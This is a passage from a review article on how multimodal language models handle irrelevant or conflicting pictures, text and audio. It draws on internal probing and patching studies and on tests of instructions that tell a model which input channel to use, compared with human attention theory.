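The drift towards "no" also depended on the answer words available. When LLaVA had to answer "true" or "false" instead, positive answers rose from 44.1% to 58.7% with a neutral introduction, and to 86.6% with the phrase about a possible caption. Wang and colleagues suggest something like caution to explain another result, in which irrelevant text made LLaVA's picture descriptions about three quarters shorter and led the model to omit less prominent objects. The rise in "true" answers is evidence against applying that explanation generally.

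Because the shift follows a formula, Wang and colleagues could partly reverse it. They estimated the multiple a and the constant b on some questions, then corrected the margins on others:

corrected margin = (margin with text − b) / a

On the questions about objects, this raised LLaVA's accuracy from 78.0% to 84.6%, close to the 86.1% it scored without the added text. The share of answers that differed from the originals fell from 16.6% to 6.1%. A correction fitted on one benchmark also worked on others, which could not have happened if the added text had changed answers at random.

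The size of the effect is less certain than its form. For the same model, benchmark and phrase, Wang and colleagues report that 2.3% of answers changed in their main results and 16.5% in a later test. They describe two ways of reading an answer, from the word the model writes and from the sign of the margin. The two methods agreed more than 90% of the time, but their disagreements might explain the difference between the two figures.

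### Irrelevant pictures beside a text question

Unrelated pictures usually lower accuracy only a little, at least in larger models. In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues added computer-generated pictures, such as landscapes and abstract art, to science questions that had no picture. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.0%. In the InternVL2 family, the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 85.6% to 79.7%, while the 8-billion-parameter model lost only one point. Two Qwen2-VL models had exactly the same accuracy with and without the pictures, but the silence experiment shows that many individual answers can change even when overall accuracy does not.

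Liu and colleagues found that irrelevant text hints usually harmed performance more than pictures did. However, some of the hints were misleading or contradictory, so the comparison is not only between harmless inputs. For one reasoning model, VL-Rethinker, contradictory hints lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, irrelevant ones by 1.3, and non sequiturs not at all. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall loss of 5.75 points that Liu and colleagues report for the same model with added hints.

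In *Irrelevance Robust Visual Question Answering (IR-VQA)*, Yang, Jiang and Zhao also add irrelevant pictures to questions that don't need them, and irrelevant text to questions about pictures. They report significant drops in accuracy, even for GPT-4o, and measure consistency separately from accuracy.

Researchers can also use *ENTRAP-VL* (Goyal, Das and colleagues, 2026) to test how a picture's content affects a model's answers. It pairs each of 700 text questions with three photographs. A question that describes an elephant, for example, comes with a photograph of an elephant, a rhinoceros or a truck. If the rhinoceros changed more answers than the truck, that would fit Treisman's idea that irrelevant material gets through more easily when it relates to what a person is attending to. Goyal and colleagues built the test for others to use and deliberately report no model results. The set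 has no blank pictures, so users would have to add some to separate the effect of a picture's content from the effect of having a picture at all.

In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested both people and five vision-language models. They asked the models to rate, from 1 to 7, how easily 2,108 words bring a mental image to mind. The ratings concern the word, so any accompanying picture should not matter. Each word appeared with no picture, a white picture, random visual noise, a photograph found by searching for that word, or a photograph found for another word.

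Even the white picture changed the ratings. Compared with no picture, it raised LLaVA-1.5's typical error from 1.64 points to 1.94 but lowered the error of Pixtral, another open model, from 2.01 to 1.40. For words that are hard to picture, a photograph found for the word itself often produced the largest error. On these words, Qwen2.5-VL's error was 1.64 with no picture, 1.53 with a photograph for another word and 2.34 with a photograph for the right word. A photograph that plausibly matched a word seems to have made the word look easier to picture than it is.

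Fifty people each rated 100 words from a set of 500, half with a white picture and half with a photograph. Together they rated every word both ways. The photographs raised people's ratings by an average of 0.39 points and the models' ratings by between 0.51 and 1.77. When the photograph was unrelated to the word, the increase was 0.05 for people but between 0.30 and 1.65 for the models.

This comparison is more direct than the one between silence and memory experiments, because people and models did the same task with the same pictures. It suggests that people are better than models at ignoring a plainly unrelated picture, although they do not ignore a related one. But the evidence on unrelated pictures is limited. Only 75 of the 500 words had unrelated pictures, the three researchers who judged relevance often disagreed, and the smallest of the models' increases was not reliably larger than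 the increase for people.

### Would any change to the prompt do the same?

Any harmless change to a prompt might alter some answers. Small differences in wording changed Qwen2-VL's score for naming ink colours from 24% to 97%, so the changes caused by silent audio may reflect a general sensitivity to prompt changes rather than a specific difficulty ignoring sound. These changes would still count as cross-modal spillover, but blocking the audio would not help a model that is just as sensitive to an extra sentence of text.

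To settle this, researchers would need to know how many answers change when they reword the question or add meaningless text of the same length. Li and colleagues don't report either comparison or a second run without sound. A second run would be useful even for models that always choose the most probable word, because the software can round numbers slightly differently depending on which requests it processes together.

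One partial baseline in their data is the focusing sentence, which lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 79.2% to 77.8% when no sound was added. None of the three sounds lowered accuracy as much when added to the original questions, so by this measure they were no more harmful than an innocuous sentence.

The other baseline is the effect of swapping one sound for another. Replacing silence with noise changed 5.7% of the same model's arithmetic answers between right and wrong, while adding silence to questions that had no sound changed 10.2%. Five seconds of either sound produce the same number of tokens, so the 5.7% reflects content alone. The higher rate for adding silence suggests that the presence of audio has an effect beyond that of small differences in its content.

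Wang and colleagues' experiments with irrelevant text have better controls. These are the results for LLaVA on the questions about objects:

| Addition | Position | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Caption phrase and irrelevant sentence | After the question | 16.5% |
| Caption phrase alone | After the question | 13.5% |
| Neutral phrase and irrelevant sentence | After the question | 14.5% |
| Neutral phrase alone | After the question | 6.7% |
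| Caption phrase and irrelevant sentence | Before the question | 3.7% |

The caption phrase changed almost as many answers by itself as it did with a sentence after it. With the neutral phrase, adding the irrelevant sentence roughly doubled the number of changes, so the sentence had some effect of its own. Position mattered even more, as the same material changed fewer than a quarter as many answers when it came before the question. These results partly support the objection, because much of the effect came from the layout and introduction rather than the content of the irrelevant sentence.

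Models also seem to react more to some disturbances than to others. In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues shuffled the visual tokens of the correct picture, and accuracy changed by a median of only 0.8 percentage points. As described earlier, a picture from a different question left accuracy lower than with no picture. Disturbance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the harm from the wrong picture. But both results measure only accuracy, so shuffling may have changed more answers than the change in accuracy suggests.

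Jiang and colleagues averaged each rating over five wordings of the question, so one awkward phrase is unlikely to have produced their results. Liu and colleagues report no comparable control for their added pictures, though one of their results suggests they needed it. When they added an irrelevant picture to questions that already had a relevant one, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 84.8%. The extra picture contained nothing that could help, so the gain must have come from some other effect of changing the input. That effect could also have hidden or exaggerated losses elsewhere in the study.

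## What studies of model internals show about where filtering fails

Researchers cannot tell from a model's answers alone, just as they cannot with people, whether it processed the meaning of an irrelevant picture and then discarded it, or never processed that meaning. With open models, they can also read and change every vector between the input and the answer. The results are mostly evidence against early selection, but nearly all of the experiments use conflicting material, and several test whether a model uses a relevant channel rather than whether it ignores an irrelevant one.

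### Reading and changing a model's vectors

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover some fact, such as an object's colour, from a model's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain the information, but the model may never use it. A good enough classifier could also read a printed word from the image's raw pixels, before the model has processed them.

Activation patching tests cause and effect by copying some of the vectors from a model's run on one input into its run on another and checking whether the answer changes. A change shows that those vectors can carry the difference between the inputs, but not that the model needs them. For this reason, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) also switch components off (ablation) in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. Steering overwrites or adds to one direction in the vectors. It can show that an experimenter can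 control a behaviour from some point in the network, but not that the model normally controls it there.

### The odd detail survives

Models often answer from memory when a picture shows something unusual, such as an animal with the wrong number of legs. To test whether the detail is lost before the language model can use it, Li and colleagues reconstructed such pictures from the models' own vectors.

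Researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct pictures from the image tokens' vectors in the last layer of three small models, then tested it on pictures of animals with an extra leg. The network had learned only from ordinary photographs, so it should have drawn a normal animal if the extra leg had disappeared from the vectors. Two people counted the legs in the reconstructions. The extra leg survived in 93.4% of them for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B, although all three models got almost none of the leg-counting questions about these animals right. Smaller tests of colour, size and weight gave rates of 92% to 98%. Fine texture came out blurred, so the result applies only to coarse features.

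The test rules out one explanation for the wrong answers, but it reveals less about filtering. In these prompts the picture comes before the instruction, and a token's vector cannot depend on later tokens. The image tokens' vectors are therefore the same whether the user then asks the model to use the picture or to ignore it. Even a perfect filter would leave the extra leg in those vectors and could act only at the tokens that follow.

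In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten models normal and recoloured versions of objects, such as a yellow and a blue banana, and measured the distance between the models' vectors for the two versions. In each model, the average distance was similar whether the model went on to answer correctly ("blue") or wrongly ("yellow"), with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. They also report that the gap between the two answers' final scores predicts success much better than this distance does (correlations of 0.847 and 0.198). The first correlation is unsurprising, because a model picks its answer from those scores.

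Information about sound can also be present inside a model without reaching its answer. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, asked Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to describe videos, half of which had another video's soundtrack. Its descriptions of the sound scored 60% with the original soundtracks and 23% with swapped ones. The researchers then converted the vectors at the sound tokens into the words they most resembled. These words, which included "horse" and "keyboard", scored 61.4%. That score has an advantage, since dozens of tokens have more chances to include the right word than one description does, but the model had still identified some sounds that it left out of its descriptions.

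### The same picture with opposite instructions

To test control directly, Li and colleagues built WhatIfVis, a benchmark of 3,049 examples in which the picture and general knowledge support different answers. One picture shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert, and the question asks what surrounds the tower. Each question comes once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. A model passes if it rates "desert" more probable than "cityscape" after the first instruction and less probable after the second.

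Six models from three families passed on an average of 14.7% of examples. When a sentence stating the same odd fact replaced the picture, they passed on 43.4%. The accuracy for each instruction separately implies this breakdown:

| Channel and model | Followed both instructions | Preferred the channel's answer both times | Preferred the answer from memory both times | Did the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
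| Picture, original | 14.7% | 31.0% | 54.2% | 0.1% |
| Sentence, original | 43.4% | 30.5% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Picture, fine-tuned | 52.7% | 9.8% | 35.7% | 1.8% |
| Sentence, fine-tuned | 86.3% | 7.0% | 6.6% | 0.1% |

In 85% of the picture examples, the instruction did not change which answer the original models preferred. The models almost never did the opposite of what the instructions asked. They tended to answer from the picture on colour and size, and from memory on surroundings, counts and weights. They passed 32.8% of the colour examples but only 0.5% of the weight examples, which showed objects on a balance.

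Li and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble using pictures than sentences, but ignore both equally well. When told to use the channel, the models followed the sentence 73.9% of the time and the picture 45.7%. When told to ignore it, they answered from memory 69.5% of the time with sentences and 68.9% with pictures. But a model can appear to ignore a picture it would not have used anyway. Of the examples in which the models followed the picture when told to, they also ignored it when told to in only 32% (14.7 / 45.7), compared with 59% for sentences. By this measure, pictures were harder to ignore. The comparison still favours sentences, because they state the odd fact outright, while a model has to work it out from a picture.

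In all three model families, the gap between the pass rates for sentences and pictures was wider in the larger model. In Qwen3.5, it grew from 18.0 points at 4 billion parameters to 55.8 points at 9 billion.

Fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) helped much more. Li and colleagues used 1,136 examples, all from the category that includes the Eiffel Tower question. The models then passed nearly 80% of new examples in that category and nearly 80% of colour examples, a category they had not trained on, so they evidently learned something general about following the two instructions. Counting improved less and weight barely at all, perhaps because both require an inference from the picture. On a stricter test that required models to write the exact answer, the average pass rate rose from 8.2% to 35.9%.

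### Where the instruction takes effect

To find the layers that handle this choice, Li and colleagues gave a model the same picture and question with each instruction, then copied attention outputs at the last token from one run to the other. Copying them in a limited band of middle to upper layers was enough to switch the answer. The widest band was layers 10 to 21 of Qwen3.5-4B. They had to use fine-tuned models because the originals passed too rarely, so the originals may handle the instruction in different layers.

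Lietzow and colleagues studied five models without fine-tuning. They showed the models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the object was in the picture or what colour it usually is. The picture was irrelevant to the second question but often determined the answer. The models named the usual colour at least 91.7% of the time with normal pictures, but only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time with recoloured ones, depending on the model.

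The researchers then took the examples in which a model answered both questions correctly and searched for the attention heads responsible. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads had a strong effect, mostly in the second half of the network. Switching off the heads that supported the requested answer changed 68% to 96% of the answers about usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. The models therefore seem to answer with the visible colour by default, unless a few heads override it.

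That default may hold only for some subjects, since the WhatIfVis models tended to answer questions about counts and weights from memory. The search also covered only successes, which were at most about 100 of 469 pictures for one model, LLaVA-NeXT. It shows what a model needs to override a picture, but not why the same heads did too little in the other cases.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' patching results seem to contradict both studies, but they copied vectors between runs with different pictures, not different instructions. Copying the last token's vector changed 0% to 1% of answers, while copying every token's vector changed 60% to 84%. Later layers could still draw on the original picture's tokens, which probably undid the change at the last token. Copying every token almost replays the other run, so its success was nearly guaranteed. The more informative result is that copying only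 the image tokens produced at least 70% of the full effect in every model tested, while copying only the text tokens produced almost none. This shows that the answer still depended on the information in the image tokens well into the network.

### Router heads and a single direction

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, looked for what controls a model's choice between two channels when both are present. They paired pictures with false captions, such as a car with "an image of a horse", and asked four models to report what either the picture or the caption showed. On the Pascal VOC photographs, probes could recover both the pictured object and the captioned one, whichever channel the question asked about. Other probes could detect almost perfectly whether the picture and caption agreed.

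The two channels were not equally prominent, however. The researchers grouped the vectors by similarity and checked whether the groups matched the pictured objects or the captioned ones. In Qwen2.5-VL on Pascal VOC, the groups matched whichever channel the model was asked about, and the model reported pictures correctly 91.7% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, the groups matched the captions even when the model was asked about the picture, and accuracy was 31.4%. Across models and datasets, the relative prominence of the requested channel in the last layer correlated with accuracy at 0.94. This correlation does not show that prominence causes the answer, because the last layer comes just before the answer and its vectors should resemble whatever the model is about to write.

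Changing individual heads gives better evidence. Hua and colleagues multiplied one head's output at the last token by various amounts and found two kinds of head. A router head favours whichever channel the question asks about, while a promotion head always favours the same one. These are Qwen2.5-VL's accuracies with the output of one head multiplied by 10:

| Head amplified | Picture, Pascal VOC | Picture, CIFAR-10 | Caption, Pascal VOC | Caption, bird colours |
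|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 34.5% | 86.0% | 78.1% |
| Router head | 95.2% | 44.5% | 92.3% | 73.2% |
| Picture promotion head | 96.3% | 47.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| Caption promotion head | 73.5% | 24.8% | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The router head improved both tasks on Pascal VOC, where the researchers found it, and the effect carried over to most other datasets. This head is close to what task-gated filtering would require. But a tenfold increase is far outside its normal range, and the model still got most CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, so the head can provide only part of the control.

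*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) distinguishes attention heads that lead a model to accept a false statement about a picture from heads that counteract this effect.

Li and colleagues controlled the choice with one direction instead of one head. They learned a vector u of length 1 and replaced the last token's vector h with

h′ = h − (u·h)u + c·u

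This replaces h's component along u with a fixed amount, c, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. One value of c favours the picture and another favours memory. With no instruction in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the average pass rate was 37.7%, compared with 14.7% for the written instructions. A random direction gave 5.9%, so the gain depended on the particular direction.

This direction plays much the same role as the task unit in Cohen and colleagues' Stroop network, and experimenters set the level of both by hand. The original models could evidently favour either source when experimenters set the direction, but the written instruction often failed to have the same effect.

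### Mixing in the early layers

A model can follow an instruction about "the image" only if it can distinguish content that came from the image from content that didn't. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) tested this in 11 models with pictures and unrelated captions. Its selectivity score runs from −1 (the model always reports the wrong channel) to 1 (it always reports the right one). The best models scored close to 1, and all but one scored above zero.

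Many models receive special marker tokens around an image, and the prompts also labelled the caption. In three of the best models, removing these markers and labels hardly affected answers to questions about the picture, but reduced selectivity for captions to about chance. Swapping them did not reverse the answers. Image and text tokens already differ so much when they enter the language model that a simple probe separated them perfectly. A caption does not differ from the rest of the text in this way, which may be why the models depended on its label.

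The markers also affect the tokens they surround. Hua and colleagues saved the vectors of the picture and caption from a normal run, then inserted them into a run without markers. In two of the three models, selectivity for captions recovered from about chance to about 0.6. They also trained vectors that made Qwen2.5-VL-32B report the wrong channel almost every time when added to the markers in early or middle layers. The method had less effect in later layers, apparently because the network had already used the information about where each item came from.

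Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compose and Fuse* that early mixing also causes errors. They gave four models small logic puzzles, each with a fact such as "Bob is curious", the rule "Curious people are purple", and a question about Bob. In one version, the deciding fact appeared in text, speech or a diagram, and the other two channels contained irrelevant facts. Average accuracy was 70.3%, compared with 94.5% when all of these facts were in text.

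That comparison exaggerates how much mixing lowers accuracy, because the models were also worse at puzzles that used only speech (74.7%) or only diagrams (65.3%). If the deciding fact appeared equally often in each channel, the fair baseline is the average of the three single-channel scores, 78.2%. Against that baseline, spreading the facts across channels lowered accuracy by about 8 points, not 24. All four models still lost accuracy by this measure.

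Wang and colleagues used probes on the models' attention patterns. The probes could identify perfectly which channel a fact came from, but were much less accurate at predicting whether the fact was useful. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the first four layers carried most of the information about the channel. The researchers then raised the softmax temperature in those layers, which means dividing the attention scores by a number above 1 before computing the weights. At a temperature of 1.8, a token that scores 4 higher than another gets about 9 times its weight instead of 55 times. More even attention gives low-scoring distractors a larger share, yet accuracy improved, so the original weights must often have favoured the wrong tokens. The same change in middle or late layers had little effect.

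The models also did better when they listed all the facts before reasoning about them in a second step. They could therefore recognise the facts, but had trouble selecting and using them in one pass. The temperature result comes from one model and one kind of puzzle. It also does not prove that the fault is in the early layers, because a change there alters the input to every later layer.

### Mismatches that do not reach the answer

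Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, report a "representation–action gap", a difference between what a model's vectors contain and what its answer reflects. They tested models with multiple-choice questions about 500 film clips with sound. Some questions contained a false detail, such as describing a maroon shirt as blue. Two of the answer options let the model reject the question because a visual or audio detail was wrong. Seven of the eight open models rejected at most 16.2% of questions with false visual details and at most 6.6% of those with false audio details.

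Probes could often identify the misleading questions from the models' vectors, but so could a classifier that saw only the wording, with 73.4% accuracy for visual details. Nguyen and colleagues therefore removed whatever the wording could predict and trained the probes again. Accuracy was then 77% to 81% for visual details and 65% to 70% for audio, excluding one model with suspiciously high scores. Two thirds of the questions in this test contained no false detail, so always answering "accurate" would score 67%. The results therefore support the claim of a gap for visual details, but hardly for audio.

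The researchers also raised the score of the rejection options whenever a probe detected a problem. On average, the models then handled about 54% of misleading questions correctly, up from about 11%, but their accuracy on ordinary questions fell from about 65% to 52%. When the researchers limited that loss to 3 points, the average of the two accuracies still rose by 9.9 points. This probe could use clues in the wording, so the gain does not show that the models had compared the question with the film.

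The film is relevant to these questions, and the models fail to use it. One experiment does bear on interference. Removing the sound raised the detection of false visual details by 5.4 to 6.4 points in Qwen2.5-Omni, Video-SALMONN-2 and Baichuan-Omni-1.5. It made little difference in four other models and reduced detection by 4.4 points in MiniCPM-o 2.6. In Qwen3-Omni, removing the picture raised the detection of false audio details by 14.4 points. Interference between sound and picture evidently depends on the model. Some of the gains may also reflect a greater tendency to reject questions. Nguyen and colleagues do not rule this out, because they do not report how removing a channel affected responses to accurate questions.

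### Which explanation fits best

Loss at perception is a poor explanation for failures that involve coarse features, because those features remain in the vectors. It explains interference even less well, because a picture's content could not bias the answer if it never reached the language model.

If channels differ in strength, that would explain why one of them tends to win. The difference could come from CLIP's vectors, which respond more to words than to ink colours, or from training. Selvakumar and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions of what it heard with the predictions of Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that receives no sound. Of Qwen2.5-Omni's words for sounds, 66% were Qwen2.5-VL's first choice and 85% were among its top three. These percentages somewhat overstate the reliance on vision, because half the videos had their original soundtracks, where a guess from the picture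 is often right. Blocking the picture in later layers also brought back much of the missing sound.

Cohen and colleagues' network has a stronger pathway for words than for ink colours, but it can still name ink colours when its task unit is active, so unequal strength alone cannot explain the failure. A model fails when one channel is stronger and the instruction has too little effect to overcome it. The WhatIfVis results fit this explanation well, since the written instruction usually left the preferred answer unchanged, while directly changing one direction inside the model often succeeded.

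Biased early mixing may contribute to weak control, because later heads have more to correct when early layers give too much weight to the wrong tokens. Experimenters have changed which channel determines the answer by intervening in early, middle and fairly late layers, so the evidence does not support a single faulty stage just before the answer.

None of this explains why five seconds of silence changes answers to arithmetic problems, since silence contains no rival answer for a router head to suppress. Researchers could study this effect by placing the audio before the question and copying the question's vectors from a run without silence into a run with it, one layer at a time. The layers at which copying restored the original answer would show where the silence had its effect.

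### How far the comparison with late selection goes

One important similarity to late selection is that models often work out the colour of an object or the source of a sound in a channel that does not determine the answer. Hua and colleagues' probes come closest to testing this directly, because they recovered the content of both channels whichever one the question asked about. Strict early selection would have removed the content of the channel the question did not ask about.

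When the model did well, the requested channel became more prominent in its internal representations, but a probe could still read the other channel. This is closer to Treisman's attenuation, in which the unattended channel is weakened, than to a process that fully analyzes both channels before choosing one. A probe cannot establish which account is right, because it may recover content too faint to affect anything else in the model.

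Layers also don't correspond well to stages of human processing. In Broadbent's theory, later stages cannot use material that the filter rejects, whereas later layers in a transformer can keep drawing on the image tokens each time the model generates a token of the answer. A layer two thirds of the way through may still be extracting information from the image while others are already making a particular response more likely.

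Prompt order also matters. Cherry's listeners knew which ear to follow before the voices began, but most of these models received the picture before the instruction, so the instruction could not change the image tokens. Late filtering therefore follows from the design and doesn't show how models select. A fairer test would put the instruction first and reconstruct the picture from the image tokens, once after "ignore the image" and once after "consider only the image". If the extra leg disappeared only in the first case, the language model would have filtered the picture before processing the question.

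## Telling a model which channel to use or ignore

Researchers can change which channel a model follows by editing its vectors, but a user can only write an instruction. A correct answer does not prove that the instruction worked. A model that answers "purple" when a user asks about the picture of the purple frog might have used the picture without the instruction, or guessed. Dassen and colleagues therefore judged instructions by two tests of correct answers. FLIP checks whether the answer changes to match an edit to the requested channel, and STAY checks whether it stays the same when the other channel is edited.

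### What a plain instruction changes

Dassen and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B on four sets of pictures paired with conflicting captions. Three sets came from existing benchmarks about the colours of objects, which object has which colour, and what a photograph shows. The researchers built the fourth, Ground-CF, to cover colour, shape, number and position. The models chose from three or four fixed answers.

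When the prompt contained no instruction, the models did not consistently follow one channel over the other. In the set about what a photograph shows, all three models followed the caption 64% to 84% of the time. On Ground-CF, both Qwen models followed the picture more than 60% of the time. Permanently strengthening one channel would therefore improve results on some tasks and worsen them on others.

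The plain instructions took forms such as "According to the image (and only the image), what is the answer?" These are the averages over all models and benchmarks, along with the results of two kinds of training:

| Request | Method | Accuracy | FLIP | STAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the picture | No instruction | 39.8% | 20.8% | 29.4% |
| Use the picture | Plain instruction | 55.5% | 36.7% | 45.5% |
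| Use the picture | One learned word | 80.0% | 66.4% | 73.3% |
| Use the picture | LoRA | 91.1% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Use the caption | No instruction | 54.6% | 42.2% | 43.5% |
| Use the caption | Plain instruction | 84.8% | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Use the caption | One learned word | 94.0% | 91.7% | 93.0% |
| Use the caption | LoRA | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The plain instruction raised FLIP by 16 percentage points for pictures and 36 for captions. Even with the instruction, about a third of the correct answers about pictures did not follow the edit, compared with 8% of those about captions. The effect also varied between tasks. Gemma's accuracy rose from 16.7% to 60.8% on the colours of objects in pictures, but only from 45.7% to 48.0% on Ground-CF pictures.

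FLIP is lower than accuracy partly because it requires two correct answers. If success before an edit were unrelated to success after it, an accuracy of 55.5% would produce a FLIP of about 31%, not far below the actual 36.7%. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the model could not recognise what the edited picture showed. STAY is better evidence of interference, because the picture remains the same. About 18% of correct answers about pictures changed when the researchers edited only the caption.

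### One learned word

Dassen and colleagues then added two new words to each model's vocabulary, one for using the picture and one for using the caption. They trained only the vectors for these words, each a list of 2,560 numbers in the two larger models. For comparison, they used LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's layers. LoRA required training between 22 million and 60 million numbers for the two requests together.

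With the new word, FLIP for pictures rose to 66.4%, so the models could often use the picture where an English sentence had failed to make them use it. This fits the earlier finding that changing one direction inside a model worked better than a written instruction. However, the new word was trained on the same kinds of questions and answers as the test, so some of the gain may come from practice with the task.

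Ordinary fine-tuning treats each picture as a separate example. Dassen and colleagues added an objective that compares the original input, C, with the edited input, C′. If m is the log-probability of an answer, v the original answer and v′ the new one, the training tries to increase two differences:

Δold = m(v given C) − m(v given C′)

Δnew = m(v′ given C′) − m(v′ given C)

The first is positive if the old answer becomes less likely after the edit, and the second if the new answer becomes more likely. With σ as the logistic function from the Stroop network, the added loss is

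−log σ(0.1 × Δold) − log σ(0.1 × Δnew)

Suppose that when the frog turns orange, the log-probability of "purple" falls from −1 to −3 and the log-probability of "orange" rises from −4 to −2. Both differences are 2, and "orange" overtakes "purple". If "orange" had risen from −6 to −4 instead, both differences would still be 2, but "purple" would remain ahead. The objective therefore rewards movement towards the new answer but doesn't guarantee a successful FLIP.

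In the two models that Dassen and colleagues used for the comparison, training on the same edited pairs without this objective improved control over captions but not over pictures. Adding the objective improved FLIP for pictures. STAY also rose in several cases, although the objective does not directly train a model to resist edits to the other channel. Adding a term that did train this resistance gave no consistent benefit and sometimes lowered FLIP.

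The researchers also tested colours, shapes, objects and other values left out of training. On these items, the average FLIP for pictures barely changed with the learned word (66.4% to 65.7%) but fell from 80.0% to 70.6% with LoRA. The items were probably a little easier than the others, because the plain instruction, which involved no training, scored slightly higher on them. The learned word's lead over the plain instruction narrowed from 30 points to 26, and LoRA's from 43 to 31. On Ground-CF alone, the learned word's score fell from 72.5% to 60.8%, largely because of questions about number and position.

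The models could not reliably explain the new words. When the researchers asked Gemma which source the word for "use the picture" referred to, it chose "the caption". A model's explanation of an instruction is therefore a poor test of whether the instruction controls its answers.

### When the evidence is hard to find

With the plain instruction to use the picture, models had FLIP scores of 11% to 19% on frames from news videos, compared with 73% to 82% with the instruction to use the text. Dassen and colleagues put chance at 25%, the expected score from guessing between two options for each of two frames. A model that always gave the same answer for both frames would score zero, so scores below 25% suggest that the models often ignored the change of frame.

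The researchers cropped each frame to the part that people had already marked as relevant, without retraining the models. Every picture score rose. For Qwen3.5-4B, FLIP rose from 16.2% to 36.4% with the plain instruction, from 20.2% to 48.6% with learned words and from 37.6% to 59.5% with LoRA. Cropping enlarged the evidence and also removed other material, so the test cannot separate the two effects. It does show that some apparent failures to obey occur because the model does not find the evidence, a problem that an instruction to use the picture does not solve.

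### Other tests of instructed reliance

In an earlier study, *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested models on 2,000 conflicts between pictures and text. Every model answered more than 95% of the questions correctly when given either channel alone, which largely rules out poor perception as the reason models follow the wrong channel. With both channels present and no instruction, Qwen2-VL-7B followed the picture 15.3% of the time. An instruction that warned of a conflict and told the model to rely on the picture raised this to 32.3%. The gain was larger for identifying objects (38.0% to 63.2%) than for counting (4.0% to 10.8%).

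Zhang and colleagues found that, as in the Dassen study, instructions to use the text generally had more effect on the models they tested than instructions to use the picture. The exceptions included Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which followed the text 35.4% of the time without an instruction and only 37.7% with one.

A model can also give the same answer under two instructions while using different evidence. To detect this, Han, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, damaged one kind of evidence at a time, for example by blurring the background or corrupting the sound, and measured how much the answer's log-probability changed. They compared these changes across instructions such as "Ignore clothing and appearance-related cues" and "Focus on vocal tone and acoustic emotion cues".

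On questions about photographs, switching instructions changed this measure of reliance by an average of 0.06 with prompts alone. With added components that Han and colleagues trained to adjust the model's processing to the instruction, the average change was 0.19. On videos of actors expressing emotions, where the face and the voice are separate channels, the figures were 0.05 and 0.18. A difference of 0.06 in log-probability changes the probability by only about 6%. The measure also doesn't include the direction of each change, so some of the effect of prompts could be noise. Han and colleagues report activity in the added components even for the prompt-only version, so that version may not represent the original model.

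All these instructions reach the language model, usually after an encoder has processed the picture without knowing the task. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) instead gives the instruction to the vision encoder. The researchers put a label with the wrong object's name in the middle of each photograph, and telling the encoder to ignore the text made it more robust to the label. Other instructions made the encoder represent the text instead of the object. This comes closer to early selection than instructing the language model does, because the task can affect the picture's vectors from the start.

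### Larger models

The Dassen study shows how instructions affect models with up to 4 billion parameters. Research on larger models has mostly examined how they respond when channels disagree, and less often whether they follow an instruction to ignore one.

In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to work out where photographs were taken. The researchers had altered the text on signs and shopfronts. When the new text named a place on another continent, the median error rose from 282 km for the original photographs to 1,347 km. Signs are usually good evidence of location, so relying on them was not necessarily a filtering failure. The effect varied widely across models. On a score that halves with roughly every 140 km of error, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 50.2 with the text removed to 44.4 with misleading text,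 while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 20.7 to 12.8.

The researchers gave two older models a prompt that warned of possible conflicts. The share of conflicts that GPT-4o-mini detected fell from 32.8% to 19.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share rose from 14.2% to 49.0%, but the model got no better at locating the photographs, so noticing that two sources disagree is evidently not enough to choose the right one.

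In recent models, the task also affects which channel has more influence. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave models a picture and a text that supported different answers, then made one of them harder to read. On arithmetic problems, five of the six open models in the main tests reacted more to less legible text than to a less legible picture. When a chart conflicted with a written report, all six reacted more to a less legible chart than to a less legible report. GPT-5.6-Luna showed both patterns, and Gemini-3.5-Flash, tested only on charts, showed the second. An instruction to favour text may therefore be harder for the same model to follow in one task than in another.

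### Does reasoning help a model obey?

Reasoning in writing before answering gives a model more time to apply an instruction, but it also adds the model's own text to the input. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning was much better than a plain instruction at getting Qwen2.5-VL-7B to follow the text (55.6% against 37.7%), but hardly better at getting Qwen2-VL-7B to follow the picture (34.2% against 32.3%).

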